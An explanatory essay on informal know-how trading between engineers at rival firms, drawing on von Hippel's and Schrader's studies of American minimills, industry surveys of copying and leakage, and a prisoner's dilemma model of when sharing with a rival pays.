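# Informal know-how trading among engineers at rival firms, and what it predicts about leakage among AI labs

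## What is know-how, and how does it get from one firm to another?

Informal know-how trading is the exchange of technical help between engineers at different firms, often competitors. There is no contract or payment, but the engineer who helps expects a similar favour in return. Eric von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, described the practice among American steelmakers, and economists, sociologists and management researchers have since looked for it in other industries and in research laboratories. Their studies bear on how far a firm can keep the benefit of what it has learned, and on how quickly technical methods pass between frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

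Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, describes a typical case. A medium-sized minimill (a steel plant that melts scrap in an electric furnace instead of starting from iron ore) was having trouble starting up a new continuous caster, a machine that turns liquid steel into billets and other semi-finished shapes. The superintendent in charge phoned a man he often met at meetings of the Association of Iron and Steel Engineers, who worked for a direct competitor and whose mill ran the same machine. The man helped, and the superintendent soon solved the problem. The man would probably have refused if he had thought the answer would hurt his own firm. The superintendent understood that he now owed a favour.

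An exchange like this doesn't appear in either firm's accounts and leaves no document for researchers to count, so most of what economists know about such calls comes from asking the people who make them.

### Know-how, tacit knowledge and rent

The superintendent got know-how over the phone, meaning practical technical skill and knowledge that engineers mostly carry in their heads. Firms often regard much of it as their property and protect it as a trade secret. Some know-how is also tacit, meaning that its holder can use it or show it but cannot fully write it down. An experienced furnace operator, for example, may hear that a melt is going wrong but be unable to describe the sound. An engineer could write down much of the rest in an afternoon but has no reason to. There were about 40 minimill producers in the United States when von Hippel wrote, so a note on the start-up faults of one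 make of caster would have had few readers, nearly all of them at other steel firms. Von Hippel observes that this kind of know-how is usually not in print, so an engineer who lacks it has to work it out or ask somebody.

Patents do not fill the gap, although each one publicly describes an invention in return for a temporary monopoly. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing to rate how well various devices protect an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new production processes, the average ratings were 3.5 for patents as a defence against copying, 4.3 for secrecy and 5.1 for a head start over rivals. For new products, patents averaged 4.3 and secrecy 3.6, presumably because a firm can hide how it makes a product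 but has to put the product itself into customers' hands. The managers' main complaint about patents was that competitors legally "invent around" them, and a lesser one was that patent documents disclose too much.

A firm with a better process often has good reason not to patent it. The economist Edwin Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, a review of work by himself and others, mentions two unpatented products that rivals could have copied faster and more cheaply if the innovator had patented them, because the application would have revealed the essential information. Mansfield adds that even when a firm does patent, the patent leaves out the surrounding know-how.

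This kind of secrecy earns a firm what economists call rent, the extra profit it makes because of what it knows. One minimill in von Hippel's interviews had found a way to roll a shape that some customers wanted and no other minimill could make. It kept the method secret for several years and earned an extra $140 on every ton. By comparison, a ton of wire rod, an ordinary minimill product, cost about $284 to make in 1981. The advantage apparently ended when some of the firm's production people explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

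### Trading, leakage, collective invention and licensing

Whether the production people leaked the rolling method or traded it badly depends on what they expected to get for it. Know-how leaks when it leaves a firm against the firm's interest and without a return. In a trade, the engineer first judges whether the information is too valuable to part with, then gives help expecting to be helped later. No one keeps a record of these favours, and von Hippel found that the steel firms did not insist on an immediate return, though their people had a clear sense of which competitors were worth talking to. He thinks the favours probably balanced over many exchanges, and he treats giving away the rolling method as an individual error of judgement within a system that worked.

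Know-how trading also excludes outsiders. Schrader's interviews with technical managers in the steel industry pointed to a norm that a firm should not pass on to a third firm what it has learned from another, though it may say that the know-how exists and refer the enquirer to the original source. In collective invention, by contrast, competing firms openly publish their technical results, so even those that contribute nothing can build on the others' improvements. The economist Robert Allen coined the term "collective invention" to describe ironmasters in nineteenth-century England. Von Hippel suspects that some of what Allen saw was trading, since the ironmasters may have published only what had already lost its value as a secret.

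Unlike all of these, a licence has a contract and a price, and the firm decides to grant it, usually through managers and lawyers. Licensing suits a whole process or a patented design. It is a poor fit for the caster problem, because the two mills would have spent more on negotiating the terms than the answer was worth. Even for patented inventions, the research managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues thought patents were less useful for earning royalties than for preventing copying. Levin and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of making licensing deals.

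Economists also use a looser term, knowledge spillover, for any benefit that one organisation gets from another's knowledge without paying its full value. The term covers leakage, collective invention and much know-how trading, so a measured spillover does not show that the source firm has lost anything.

### The channels

Conversation between engineers is one of many ways know-how gets from one firm to another. Levin and colleagues asked the research managers they surveyed to rate seven ways of learning about a competitor's new technology, again on a scale from 1 to 7. The questionnaire combined publications and technical meetings in one item and had no item for plant visits or suppliers.

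| Channel | What it can carry | Average rating in the survey by Levin and colleagues (new processes / new products) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a rival's engineers | Answers to particular questions, including what did not work; little that needs showing | 3.6 / 3.6 |
| Job moves | Whatever the new employee remembers, tacit skill included | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| Plant visits | Layout and equipment, as far as a trained eye can read them | no item |
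| Shared suppliers | Changes to machinery that a supplier's staff see at several customers | no item |
| Conferences and trade meetings | Results that a firm will present in public, and more in private talk | 4.1 / 4.1 |
| Publications | Written results that a firm is content for everyone to have | 4.1 / 4.1 |
| Taking products apart | Design and materials; less about how the maker produced them | 4.1 / 4.8 |
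| Patent documents | The claimed invention without the know-how around it | 3.9 / 4.0 |
| Licences | Whatever the contract covers | 4.6 / 4.6 |

The managers ranked a firm's own research first among ways of learning about another firm's technology, scoring it 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products. Research can serve this purpose because a team that knows a rival has succeeded can set out to find how. One manager pointed out that such work often helps the firm's own projects too.

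Conversation ranked last of the seven on average, which is evidence against the view that engineers' talk matters a great deal. But the average may mislead for two reasons. First, it hides large differences between industries. Levin and colleagues sorted the 130 lines of business by how firms learn about new processes, and in one group of 43, personal channels scored highest, with conversation at 4.8 and hiring at 5.1. (The grouping fitted the data loosely, and the corresponding group for new products had only ten members.) Second, the respondents were high-level research managers, who may not hear about their engineers' phone calls. Von Hippel's pilot interviews outside steel suggested that engineers in some industries traded half in secret, without the clear approval that top managers gave in the minimills. If so, a survey of managers would understate conversation, though nobody can tell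 from these data by how much.

Managers who rated one channel as effective, whether it was conversation, hiring, or publications or meetings, also tended to rate the others as effective. One would expect this if the same people use all three channels, for example by meeting at a conference, phoning each other the next year and perhaps later becoming colleagues.

Firms can close some channels more easily than others. Von Hippel asked the steelmakers whether they could keep a process secret. Members of steelmaking associations, including competitors, toured each other's plants by invitation, and a firm could stop inviting them. But it could hardly shut out the companies that sold and repaired its equipment, whose staff quickly noticed modifications and told others about them. Customers also asked for tours to check quality. Still, most of the steelmakers believed they could protect know-how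 that really mattered to them, and the years of extra profit on the rolled shape suggest that at least one of them was right.

### How soon rivals learn, and how cheaply they copy

Economists had no systematic figures on how fast technical information reaches competitors until Mansfield collected some from 100 American firms in 1985. He found that, on average, rivals have information about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Information about the detailed nature and workings of the new product or process generally gets out within about a year. The two periods presumably start at different times, since a firm decides to develop something well before it has a result. On these averages, competitors would know about a three-year project by its halfway point at the latest.

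Lags measured through citations are longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2004) found that the most common delay between a piece of work and its citation by another firm was 3.3 years for scientific work and 4.8 years for technology. Part of the difference from Mansfield's figures is because a firm can cite research only after doing and writing up work of its own, whereas Mansfield tried to measure when rivals get the information.

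A competitor may learn within a year how a new product works and still lack the know-how to make it cheaply. In an earlier study, Mansfield and two co-workers compared the cost of legal imitation with the cost of the original innovation for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Imitators spent on average about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long. (For 14 of the products no imitator had yet appeared, so the innovating firm supplied an estimate.) But for about one product in seven, imitation cost as much as the innovation or more, often because the innovator had better know-how, built up through long experience with related products, that rivals could not easily acquire.

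Levin and colleagues surveyed managers about copying across a much broader range of businesses, and the answers depended heavily on what was being copied. For a typical unpatented process, the median manager in 109 of 127 lines of business estimated that copying would cost no more than three quarters of the innovator's research spending. In 74 of 129 lines, the median manager thought a competitor could do it within a year. Typical unpatented products were slightly easier to copy. Major innovations took longer. The median manager expected a major unpatented process to be copied within a year in only 22 of the 129 lines, and in one to three years in most. If a major process was patented, the median manager in 36 of 127 lines expected copying to cost more than the original work or to be impossible in time to be useful.

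These are managers' opinions about their industry, and respondents within one industry often disagreed. The sample also excluded firms without publicly traded securities, which left out most start-ups. But the broad pattern, that ordinary improvements are cheap to copy and major ones much less so, appeared for both products and processes.

### Leakage or trade?

Mansfield called this flow of know-how "leakage of information" and argued that its speed is one reason many firms struggle to profit from their own innovations. If a rival has the details within a year and pays two thirds of the cost, the innovator has in effect subsidised a competitor, and firms will do less research than they should. Von Hippel replies that firms get later help in return for some of the know-how they share. A steel firm that answers a rival's question about its caster may later get an answer that saves it months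 of trial and error.

Levin and colleagues' survey gives some support to Mansfield's point that cheap duplication hurts innovators. But Schrader uses the same survey to argue that a firm loses little by telling a competitor something the competitor could soon have worked out alone, so a modest favour in return may make up for the loss. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that easy learning weakens the incentive to do research but also spares firms some wasteful repetition of each other's work.

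If calls between engineers at rival firms are leakage, a firm should discourage them, whereas if they are trade, it may do better to allow them. Schrader's survey of 294 steel-industry managers supported the trade account. Mansfield's survey measured when rivals had the information, and the survey by Levin and colleagues measured what it would cost rivals to copy. These surveys cannot settle the question because neither measured what the rivals gave in return. That would take evidence on particular requests for help, showing whether the engineer held back what would have hurt his employer and whether the person who asked ever returned the favor.

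## Do engineers at rival firms help each other?

Engineers at rival American steel firms often helped each other in the 1980s, and did so knowingly. Eric von Hippel and Stephan Schrader, both at MIT's Sloan School of Management, gathered evidence on specific requests for help. Von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven steel firms, and Schrader then sent a questionnaire to several hundred more managers. Both looked mainly at minimills, whose economics explain why phoning a rival for help was worthwhile.

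Minimills melt scrap, cast it and roll it into bars, rods and similar shapes. Many of these are commodities. A builder can buy much the same reinforcing bar from another mill, so a mill gains mostly by lowering its costs. Von Hippel cites 1981 costs for a ton of wire rod of $93 for scrap, $60 for labour and $45 for energy. A mill can do little about the price of scrap, but labour and energy, which made up 37 per cent of the total cost, depend partly on how well its people run the plant.

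Steelmakers were improving in small steps. Schrader quotes figures showing that between 1975 and 1985 the average time from one batch of steel to the next fell by 70 per cent and the labour needed per ton by 47 per cent, although furnaces, casters and rolling mills still worked on the same principles. One firm was trying out a flatter furnace roof so that its crew could load scrap faster. Others reshaped the rollers in their rolling mills. Firms also differed in how well they used identical machines. One American minimill claimed that 98 per cent of its steel tubing came out good, on equipment from which a French competitor got only 75 per cent. This kind of know-how is useful enough to phone someone about, but rarely valuable enough to justify a contract.

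### Eleven steel firms

For *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, von Hippel (1986) chose the four largest firms on a trade journal's list of 45 American companies with minimills and drew six more from the list at random. He interviewed plant managers and others who knew the production process, mostly by telephone, and asked whether they traded proprietary know-how with competitors, with whom, and what they held back. He also asked each to name any firm that behaved differently. Some named Quanex, a Houston steelmaker that was not on the list, and he added it as the eleventh firm.

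All ten firms on the list traded know-how. Some had trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent their own people to a competitor's plant to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The firms were selective about their trading partners. A manager at Bayou Steel in Louisiana said how much they traded depended on "what the other guy knows", and one at Chaparral, in Texas, said that a firm that closed its plant to Chaparral's people would find Chaparral's closed too. Top managers knew about the trading and approved of it. They set some general guidelines but otherwise left the decisions to the employees doing the trading.

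Some of the minimill managers said they traded know-how with direct competitors. Others tried not to, though they realised that a friendly firm might pass the information on to a competitor. In the industry's early years, the cost of moving steel had kept most minimills out of each other's markets, but by the 1980s there were many more of them and neighbouring plants competed hard.

All ten minimills in von Hippel's small sample reported trading know-how. He calculates that if only half of all minimills traded, he would have had less than a one per cent chance of finding so many traders. But he deliberately picked the four largest firms, so only the six chosen at random can represent the rest of the industry. If only six in ten minimills traded, a random sample of six would still be all traders about one time in twenty. Most minimills therefore probably traded, but the interviews don't show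 whether nearly all did. Von Hippel could check managers' claims to have invented something, but not what they told him about their trading. He trusted their accounts because managers at different firms independently described the same behaviour in detail.

Quanex allowed no plant visits, and its managers gave two reasons for keeping to themselves. They believed they had nothing to learn from rival firms, which some of the other interviewees disputed. They also said that Quanex was not really a minimill but a specialty steelmaker using a similar process, and that secrecy was normal among specialty producers. Von Hippel found this second claim very interesting, since comparing two industries with nearly the same technology and opposite habits would let researchers isolate what makes firms trade know-how, but he did not follow it up. Schrader's survey, which covered specialty steelmakers as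 well as minimills, casts some doubt on the managers' claim. More than four fifths of his respondents had helped someone at another steel firm within the year, and he could hardly have found so many if the specialty producers in his sample mostly kept silent.

### From conference to phone call

Engineers find people to trade know-how with long before they need help. They meet at conferences and association meetings, and each privately notes who knows what. Whom they meet depends on how specialized the conference is. Von Hippel's example of a narrow one is the "Melter's Guild" of furnace operators, where nearly everyone an engineer meets works for a direct competitor. At the Materials Research Society, the same engineer would meet people from many industries.

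Later something goes wrong in the plant, and the engineer calls the person on the list most likely to know the answer. That person considers how much the information matters to his own firm's competitive position, and declines if it seems vital. In von Hippel's simple model of the payoffs, trading is worthwhile as long as having the know-how exclusively adds little to its value. The person also considers whether the caller is likely to be useful in future, judging partly by the questions, which show how much the caller understands.

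If both judgements are favourable, the engineer answers or sends the caller on to someone better informed. He may go to some trouble, such as running a special simulation on his firm's computer. The caller tries the advice at once, so he soon learns what it was worth. He now owes a favour to his helper or to someone the helper later refers to him. Nobody has asked a manager or a lawyer, so arranging the exchange takes little more effort than the call.

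An engineer may misjudge what he is giving away. The firm that lost its $140-a-ton rolling secret at a trade association meeting had a generally open policy, but it had kept that method to itself for several years. So its people could usually tell what to keep secret, but one misjudgement ended the firm's monopoly.

### Schrader's survey

Interviews with engineers who share know-how can show that the practice exists. Learning what decides whether an engineer helps also requires cases of refusal, which Schrader designed his survey to collect.

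He first interviewed 44 managers and technical employees in the industry. In August 1987 he mailed a questionnaire to 477 technical managers, such as melt shop superintendents and chief engineers, at 127 specialty steel and minimill companies. He left out top managers because the interviews suggested that they swapped views about the market but seldom technical information. Of the 448 people he reached, 294 gave usable answers, a response rate of 65.6 per cent, and they worked at 103 of the firms.

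Within the previous year, 85 per cent of the managers Schrader surveyed had received a request for specific technical information from someone at another firm, and 19 per cent had received ten or more. Eighty-three per cent had helped at least once. On a scale of importance from 1 to 7, 61 per cent gave colleagues at other steel firms at least 5 as a source of technical information. On average, only colleagues within their own firm rated significantly higher, while suppliers, customers, journals and conference talks did not. This is nearly the reverse of the ranking that Levin and colleagues got from research directors, who put conversation with a rival's engineers last. People in the steel industry may simply talk to their rivals more than people in other industries do. But Schrader also surveyed the people who exchanged the information, and they would know better than research directors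 how often this happened.

For the main part of the survey, Schrader asked half the sample to describe the last time they had given a colleague at another steel firm the information he asked for, and the other half to describe the last time they had not. Asking about the latest case meant that managers didn't have to generalise about themselves and had less room to pick a flattering example. They described 119 cases of help and 85 of refusal. Another 43 managers in the refusal half had received requests but turned none down, so about two thirds of those in that half who had received a request had refused at least one. Almost nobody refused everyone, so engineers were choosing which requests to grant.

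To see how they sorted them, Schrader reduced his long list of questions to eight scores for each request. Some came straight from the answers. For the others he used factor analysis, a method that merges questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. He then compared help with refusal by probit analysis, a statistical method for outcomes that can go only one of two ways. It assumes that each manager has some inclination to help, which nobody observes, and that this inclination is a weighted sum of the eight scores plus an element of chance. He helps if the total is above zero. In symbols,

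P(help) = Φ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈)

where the x's are the scores, the β's are their weights and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A weighted sum of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of help, a sum of 1 means 84 per cent and a sum of −1 means 16 per cent. The computer searches for the weights that make the pattern of help and refusal in the data most probable. Schrader put all eight scores on a common scale first, so that a larger weight means a stronger influence.

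| Score | What went into it | Effect on the chance of help |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Whether the decision would change the caller's willingness to help later | Raised it; the strongest of the eight |
| Caller's technical knowledge | The caller's expertise, and his firm's technical standing and success | Raised it |
| Other sources | Whether the caller could find the answer elsewhere or work it out | Raised it |
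| Low competitive importance | Maintenance, safety and environmental rules, simpler work | Raised it, but significantly only in the larger data set |
| Direct competition | Whether the two firms sold similar products to the same customers | Lowered it |
| Importance to the helper's own firm | Including whether the information improved product quality | Lowered it |
| Importance to the caller | Value to the caller and his firm | No significant effect |
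| Friendship | Personal relationship and past exchanges | No significant effect |

The firms' owners would have wanted roughly this pattern. A manager in the pilot interviews told other mills about a new kind of brick that made furnace linings last longer, because he expected them to hear of it from the manufacturer anyway. The way managers treated quality also fits the owners' interests. Schrader argues that steel firms set prices with little regard to the cost of the next ton, since they would rather sell at a loss than leave expensive plant idle. A rival that learns to lubricate its bearings better will therefore earn more per ton but probably won't cut its price, whereas one that learns to keep streaks of lead out of its rolled steel may take customers away. Managers seem to have made the same distinction, since their answers about quality were correlated with their answers about importance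 to the firm.

About 29.4 per cent of the transfers went to likely competitors. In a trial run, asking directly whether the caller worked for a competitor had put people off the questionnaire, probably because they felt there was a right answer. Schrader instead had managers rate from 1 to 7 how similar the two firms' products were and how far they sold to the same customers. He multiplied the two ratings, took the square root, and counted a score of 5 or more as likely competition. For example, two firms with identical products (7) and a fair overlap in customers (4) would score 5.3. The exact percentage depends on the cutoff, but a sizeable minority of the help went to firms that could have used it against the giver. The other results indicate that most of this help would do little harm.

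Several of the managers in the pilot interviews called most of their trading partners friends or good acquaintances. Schrader explains the missing effect of friendship by arguing that it decides who calls whom, since asking a friend is less awkward, but that the answer then depends on other things. The survey covers only requests that somebody made, so it can't show how many calls never took place because the engineer with the problem knew nobody at the mill with the answer.

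The result for expected return deserves more caution. Schrader asked in half the cases whether giving the information would change the manager's chances of getting help from the caller later, and in the other half whether not giving it would. The scale ran from 1 (much less likely) through 4 (no change) to 7 (much more likely). Few managers would expect refusing to improve their chances, so the answers for refusals would fall mostly at 4 or below and the answers for transfers at 4 or above. Unless Schrader reversed the scale for refusals, part of this effect comes from how he worded the question.

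A comparison within the 119 transfers avoids this problem. Among managers who thought their information mattered a lot to the caller, about 70 per cent ticked one of the two highest points on the scale, compared with about 48 per cent of those who thought it mattered less. Help earned more goodwill when it was worth more, as one would expect of a trade. This may be why the caller's need had no direct effect on the decision but influenced it through the return the manager expected. A single favour changed less in old relationships, presumably because the two people already relied on each other.

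These are still expectations, because Schrader did not check whether the callers later returned the favour. The managers were also explaining past decisions, for which it is easy to think of a businesslike reason. Someone who had given away a valuable secret to please a friend would have been reluctant to tell a researcher. At least one answer was missing for 45 per cent of refusals, against 18 per cent of transfers. Schrader estimated the missing answers where there were only one or two, which raised the number of usable cases from 147 to 183, and most of the results held in both sets. There is good evidence that engineers considered their firm's interests, but weaker evidence on whether the firm got enough in return.

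### Passing it on

A firm that helps a non-competitor also risks having its know-how passed on to somebody else. Schrader's interviewees described a norm against this. A third firm that wanted the information had to ask the original source, which could decide whether to help and would be owed a favour if it did.

If steelmakers kept to this rule, know-how spread only with permission, so helping one rival did not give it to the whole industry. Engineers had some reason to follow the rule. Schrader reports that news of bad behaviour travelled fast in the industry, so an engineer who cheated one partner risked his standing with several.

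The evidence for the rule comes from the pilot interviews, and Schrader calls it anecdotal. Nobody has measured how often people broke the rule. Some of von Hippel's managers did not count on it, since they worried that help given to a distant firm would reach a nearby competitor. Von Hippel also points out that a firm could profit by quickly passing on in trade what it had learned from others, because the next recipient cares only that the information is new to him. He did not know whether any firm did this. In an industry with about 40 producers who kept meeting at the same associations, a firm that did would probably have become known for it.

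### Do firms that trade do better?

Schrader also asked the managers how much their firm took part in informal exchange and how successful it was, on a scale from 1 (well below the industry average) to 7 (well above). The average success rating was 4.7 for firms that did not take part and 5.8 for firms that took an active part. The difference is highly statistically significant, and Schrader suggests that trading improves performance.

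His data do not establish that. The same person supplied both ratings, and someone pleased with his firm may rate it as both successful and well connected. The ratings are also somewhat inflated, since even the non-traders put themselves above the middle of the scale. Across the whole sample, the correlation between taking part and success was 0.19, so one accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other. When several managers from one firm replied, they tended to agree on its success, and which firm a manager worked for accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in the success ratings. The ratings were therefore not mere noise, but this agreement does not show what caused the success.

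The causation may well run the other way. In Schrader's own probit analysis, engineers were more willing to help a caller whose firm they saw as successful and technically advanced, so a firm that is already doing well will get more answers. Schrader also argues that trading rewards research, because a firm that stops developing its own know-how soon has nothing to offer. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to follow the same firms for several years and use profits or productivity from their accounts instead of managers' opinions.

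### German steel

The closest thing to a second test is *Informal Cooperation in the US and Germany* (Sattler and Schrader, 1998), which compared 438 managers at American and German steel companies. The German managers were in touch with colleagues at other firms more often, but what they passed on mattered less to the firms that received it. Other things equal, they were more likely than the Americans to withhold information of considerable importance to the other firm.

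Sattler, Schrader and Lüthje (1999), in a second version of the study, found that the Germans were in contact more often than the Americans, which fits the common view that German business is cooperative and American business competitive. But the information the Germans exchanged was not more valuable. Schrader (1995), in *Gaining Advantage by 'Leaking' Information*, concluded that the American managers were apparently the more efficient traders, since the best favour to offer is one that helps the recipient a lot and hurts the giver little. He also found that managers in both countries tended to follow the rules that make trading worthwhile. Engineers who talk often may therefore be exchanging very little.

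### Other industries

The evidence is thinner outside steel. Von Hippel and his students did pilot interviews in several other American industries and found trading widespread in some and nearly absent in others. It was common among aerospace firms and among makers of waferboard, a building panel similar to plywood. An aerospace engineer who couldn't mould a new composite material precisely enough phoned an acquaintance at a rival firm, who told him what his own firm had learned about mould design and temperatures. Waferboard engineers whose machine kept jamming learned from competitors that the solution depended on how wet the wood was. But aerospace engineers said they stopped trading when an important government contract was coming up, and resumed after it was awarded.

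By contrast, the students found little or no trading among firms that make parts from powdered metal, or among producers of klenow, an enzyme used in biology labs. Von Hippel presents these results as anecdotes, does not say how many people he and his students spoke to, and does not explain the difference.

Kraft (cheese), IBM (computers) and Procter & Gamble (paper goods) energetically suppressed know-how trading by their employees, while smaller producers of the same goods were less strict. Perhaps the big firms thought they already had what they needed in-house, as Quanex did. Big steel firms still traded. Nucor and Chaparral, the two minimill companies with major development programmes, chose partners as well equipped as themselves.

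A ban may lead engineers to trade know-how in secret. Von Hippel thinks that engineers in firms that frown on trading either give it up or do it furtively and badly. As a middle course, managers can supervise the trading, and von Hippel and Schrader (1996), in *"Managed" Informal Information Trading*, use the oil scouts of exploration companies as an example. They observe that many managers hesitate to allow such exchanges without oversight or records because they fear losses. No steel firm that Schrader came across had detailed rules about what its people could say. He thought such rules would be hard to keep up to date, and that firms would do better to make sure their engineers knew enough about company strategy to judge for themselves.

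Von Hippel cites two other studies, both from outside American industry, as signs that know-how trading may be widespread. Thomas Allen, another MIT researcher, and his colleagues traced the most significant recent change in products or processes at each of 102 Irish, Spanish and Mexican firms. About 23 per cent of the important information behind those changes came through personal contact with firms in the same industry. For example, managers visiting a trade show abroad might be invited to a plant and come home with a new technique. We can't tell from Allen's figure whether the visitors gave anything back. The sociologist Harry Collins studied university and government scientists building a type of gas laser, and found that nearly every laboratory preferred to give information to those who had something to return.

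The semiconductor industry is a harder test than steel, because its technology moved faster and its engineers changed jobs more often. Appleyard's *How Does Knowledge Flow?* (1996) found that public sources of technical data played a larger part in knowledge sharing among chip firms than among steelmakers. They also played a larger part in Japan than in the United States, where employees preferred private channels. Her sample was 134 employees of chip makers and their equipment suppliers, 96 of them at American firms and only 27 at Japanese ones, so the national comparison rests on few people. Most of the ways chip firms shared knowledge put few limits on what the recipient could do with it, a looser arrangement than the steelmakers' rule about third firms.

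Chip engineers did share privately in a fiercely competitive industry, but more of what they learned was already public. Private favours therefore had less to add, or at least the useful ones were more specialised. Appleyard's work does not show whether the engineers weighed each request as the steel managers did. Schrader thought they might not, because engineers have less reason to guard a firm's interests where people change employers often and the firm can hardly tell what each of them contributes. However, a master's thesis on aerospace by Theofanis Gavrilis, which Schrader cites as a pilot study in such an industry, found patterns like those in steel.

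Nobody appears to have repeated Schrader's survey since 2010, in steel or anywhere else. Later surveys of engineers in regional clusters mainly cover what people learn from their contacts and leave out refused requests. The best evidence on why an engineer helps a rival is still the 204 decisions that steel managers described in 1987, when people usually reached colleagues at other mills by phone.

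## When does it pay a firm to share know-how with a rival?

A firm gains by sharing know-how with a rival if what it learns in return is worth more than the advantage it gives up. The managers in Schrader's survey seem to have weighed requests in much this way. Von Hippel's small model of the trade-off is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each is tempted not to.

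The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. In the general game, a player earns t by defecting while the other cooperates, r if both cooperate, p if both defect and s by cooperating while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if t > r > p > s. Game theorists usually add that 2r > t + s, so that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other. For two firms, cooperating means sharing know-how with the other.

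### Von Hippel's payoffs

Suppose two rival firms each have a piece of know-how that the other lacks, and the two pieces are equally valuable. A firm earns a rent of R from know-how it has shared with its rival and R + ΔR from know-how it has kept to itself, so sharing costs it ΔR.

If both firms share, each has two shared pieces of know-how, worth 2R. If neither shares, each has one exclusive piece, worth R + ΔR. If only one shares, it has just its own piece, which is no longer exclusive and is worth R. The other firm has that piece and its own secret, worth 2R + ΔR in total.

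| What the firm and its rival do | Payoff to the firm | R = 10, ΔR = 4 | R = 10, ΔR = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps quiet, rival tells | t = 2R + ΔR | 24 | 32 |
| Both tell | r = 2R | 20 | 20 |
| Both keep quiet | p = R + ΔR | 14 | 22 |
| Firm tells, rival keeps quiet | s = R | 10 | 10 |

Keeping quiet earns a firm ΔR more than telling, whatever the rival does. In the third column, it earns 24 instead of 20 if the rival tells, and 14 instead of 10 if it doesn't. In a single exchange, neither firm would tell. But two firms that trade get 20 each, compared with 14 each if both stay silent, so over many exchanges both do better by trading. In the last column, mutual silence earns each firm 22 and trading only 20. Trading beats mutual silence only if 2R > R + ΔR, or R > ΔR. The condition 2r > t + s reduces to the same inequality.

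Whether R exceeds ΔR depends partly on how many firms already have the know-how. Suppose nobody can make a certain product without it. In a textbook model where producers have equal costs, face a straight-line demand curve and compete by choosing how much to make, each of n producers earns a profit proportional to 1/(n + 1)². A sole producer, like the minimill that alone could roll a special shape, earns 1/4 and would earn 1/9 after telling one rival. R is then 0.11 and ΔR is 0.14, so it should not swap the secret for an equally valuable one. If two firms can already make the product and one tells a third, its profit falls from 1/9 to 1/16. R is then 0.063 and ΔR is 0.049, so the swap pays.

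In the case with three producers, the other firm that already had the know-how loses as much as the firm that shared it, and gets nothing in return. Two firms can therefore gain from a trade that harms the other firms that have the know-how.

### How much the future has to matter

Von Hippel expects trading to pay in the long run if R > ΔR. He does not work out how much a firm must value future returns for this to hold, but it can be derived from his payoffs. Suppose the two firms trade repeatedly and each will refuse all further trades with a partner that withholds know-how. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one dollar due at the next exchange. It is lower when exchanges are rare or when there may not be another.

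A firm that withholds know-how gains ΔR once but loses R − ΔR at every later exchange, a loss with a present value of δ(R − ΔR)/(1 − δ). Trading therefore lasts if the discount factor δ is at least ΔR/R. If R = 10, δ must be at least 0.4 when ΔR = 4 and at least 0.9 when ΔR = 9. The threshold is the same if the firms take turns, as they do when engineers phone each other for help, because a firm gives up ΔR with each favour and gets R back next time.

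If two engineers help each other about once a year and their firms discount the future by 10 per cent a year, δ is about 0.91. If there is only an even chance that the other engineer will still be in the same job next year, δ drops to about 0.45. Ordinary favours are still worthwhile at that level, but sharing know-how whose ΔR is more than about 45 per cent of its R is not.

The rule assumes that a firm can tell when its partner withholds know-how. But an engineer who says "we never solved that either" may be telling the truth, and the engineer who asked often has no way to check. Bad advice is easier to catch, since the engineer who asked tries it straight away.

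### Leaders and laggards

Von Hippel's base case assumes that the two firms' know-how is equally valuable. If it isn't, his reasoning gives a separate condition for each firm. Firm A gains from a trade with firm B only if the rent A would earn from B's know-how exceeds the ΔR on its own know-how, and the same condition applies to B.

Suppose A is the technical leader. Telling B costs A 12, and B's know-how would earn A only 5. Telling A costs B 2, and A's know-how would earn B 20. B would gain 18 from the exchange, but A would lose 7 and should refuse. A leader thus has little reason to trade with a laggard. This fits von Hippel's observation that a steel firm offered valuable know-how only to firms that could return something comparable. Schrader likewise argues that a firm does better to exchange information with a firm at the technical forefront than with one that barely keeps up.

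Sharing can still benefit the leader in two cases. The laggard may be too weak to do much with what it learns, so ΔR is small, or it may pay for the know-how. In the example, any fee between 7 and 18 would leave both firms better off, but managers would have to negotiate a contract. Von Hippel reports that oil and chemical companies often license know-how formally because each piece is worth so much. He thinks informal trade works best for smaller pieces that somebody in the network already has and that only secrecy protects.

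Selling know-how to a rival is not always worthwhile, even when the rival would pay for it. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) models two firms racing through a project with several equally difficult steps. Whenever one firm is ahead, it can offer to sell the other the result of a completed step. If the market can support two competitors, a firm that falls behind keeps going, and the leader's incentive to sell declines steadily as the project nears the market. If only one firm can be profitable, a firm that falls behind drops out. Selling to it would keep a competitor in the race, so the leader's incentive to share may be weakest at the start. The common intuition that rivals share early research and guard late research therefore depends on the market being profitable enough for both firms.

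### What raises and lowers ΔR

An engineer who phones a rival for help can usually manage without it. In von Hippel's aerospace example, the firm struggling to mould a composite part precisely enough was still producing it, though with much effort and a lot of scrap, and its engineer could have found the solution himself with enough time and money. The waferboard mill with the jamming machine could have kept stopping it to clear out the wood. Helping such a firm saves it trouble but doesn't change which firm wins. Von Hippel compares this to rivals who run the same machine and lend each other spare parts. If they all refused, none would be ruined, but all would have more downtime or need larger stocks of spares.

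A deadline can change this, which would explain why the aerospace engineers paused their trading before important government contracts. In the model, a bid temporarily raises ΔR. If a rival needs six months to work out the answer but bids are due in three, the firm that already has it may win the whole contract as a result. After the award, the same know-how is again worth only a few months' head start.

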